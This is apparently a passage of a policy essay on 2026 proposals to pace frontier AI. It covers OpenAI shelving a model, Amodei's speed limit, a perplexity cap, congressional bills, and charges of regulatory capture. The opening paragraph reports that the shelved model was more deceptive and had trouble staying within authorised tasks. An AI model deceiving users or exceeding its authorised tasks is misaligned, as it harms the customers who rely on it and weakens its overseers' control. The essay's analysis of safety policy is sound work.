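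OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Epoch AI found that it roughly tied Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI therefore seems to have lost weeks of sales of an improved model but stayed among the leading developers.

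OpenAI's decision to wait is weak evidence that a developer will withhold something its customers want. Few customers would pay for an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its task, so waiting served both OpenAI's commercial interest and public safety.

Another OpenAI decision shows how a developer can work around its own limit. On 7 August, the company restricted research on its Astra models because of preliminary evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the research OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%, although researchers lost whatever they could learn only from Astra.

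### Which component would each proposal cap?

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

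Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days on its own and has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much longer a wait a leading developer will accept when its rivals must wait too. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though other news may have contributed.

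The wait would not limit any component of agency in the products customers buy. In AI research, it would delay every component of the newest model at once, while older agents kept working. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 75-day wait would set research back by about 15 days of work at the old pace.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

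A perplexity limit would restrict how well a model can predict text, which gives it much of its general ability, so of the four components the limit comes closest to restricting generality. It would not directly restrict autonomy, horizon or memory, and it could encourage longer horizons. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which is how they train models to complete long tasks.

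Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main limit | Component it would cap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | None in products; all of them for a time in AI research |
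| Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed human ability | Mostly generality |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models | None directly |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for unintended actions that harm third parties | Execution autonomy, indirectly |

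The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting a particular component, because liability would make unchecked actions more expensive for developers. A rule that only required approval before release, like the MONITOR Act's, would still let a developer use an unreleased model in its own research.

No American law can bind every competitor. Catalini and colleagues model a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. If ψ is 0.8 and only one country gives up 10 points of capability, its security falls by 10. If both give up 10 points, each country's security falls by only 2. A limit shared with China would therefore reduce US security much less than one the US adopted alone, provided each side could verify the other's compliance. Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while the US keeps its export controls.

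### The charge of regulatory capture

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves. Karpf accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the company currently in the lead should set the pace for everyone. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster.

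If every developer must wait 75 days after each large improvement, the leader may keep its advantage at less expense. But the limit can still be useful, because in the payoff example both developers earn more when they both keep the cap. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger rules and companies to remain liable even if they comply with the law. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably oppose both.

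There would be more reason to suspect regulatory capture if the final law imposed the same large cost on every developer. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% at one with $100 million.
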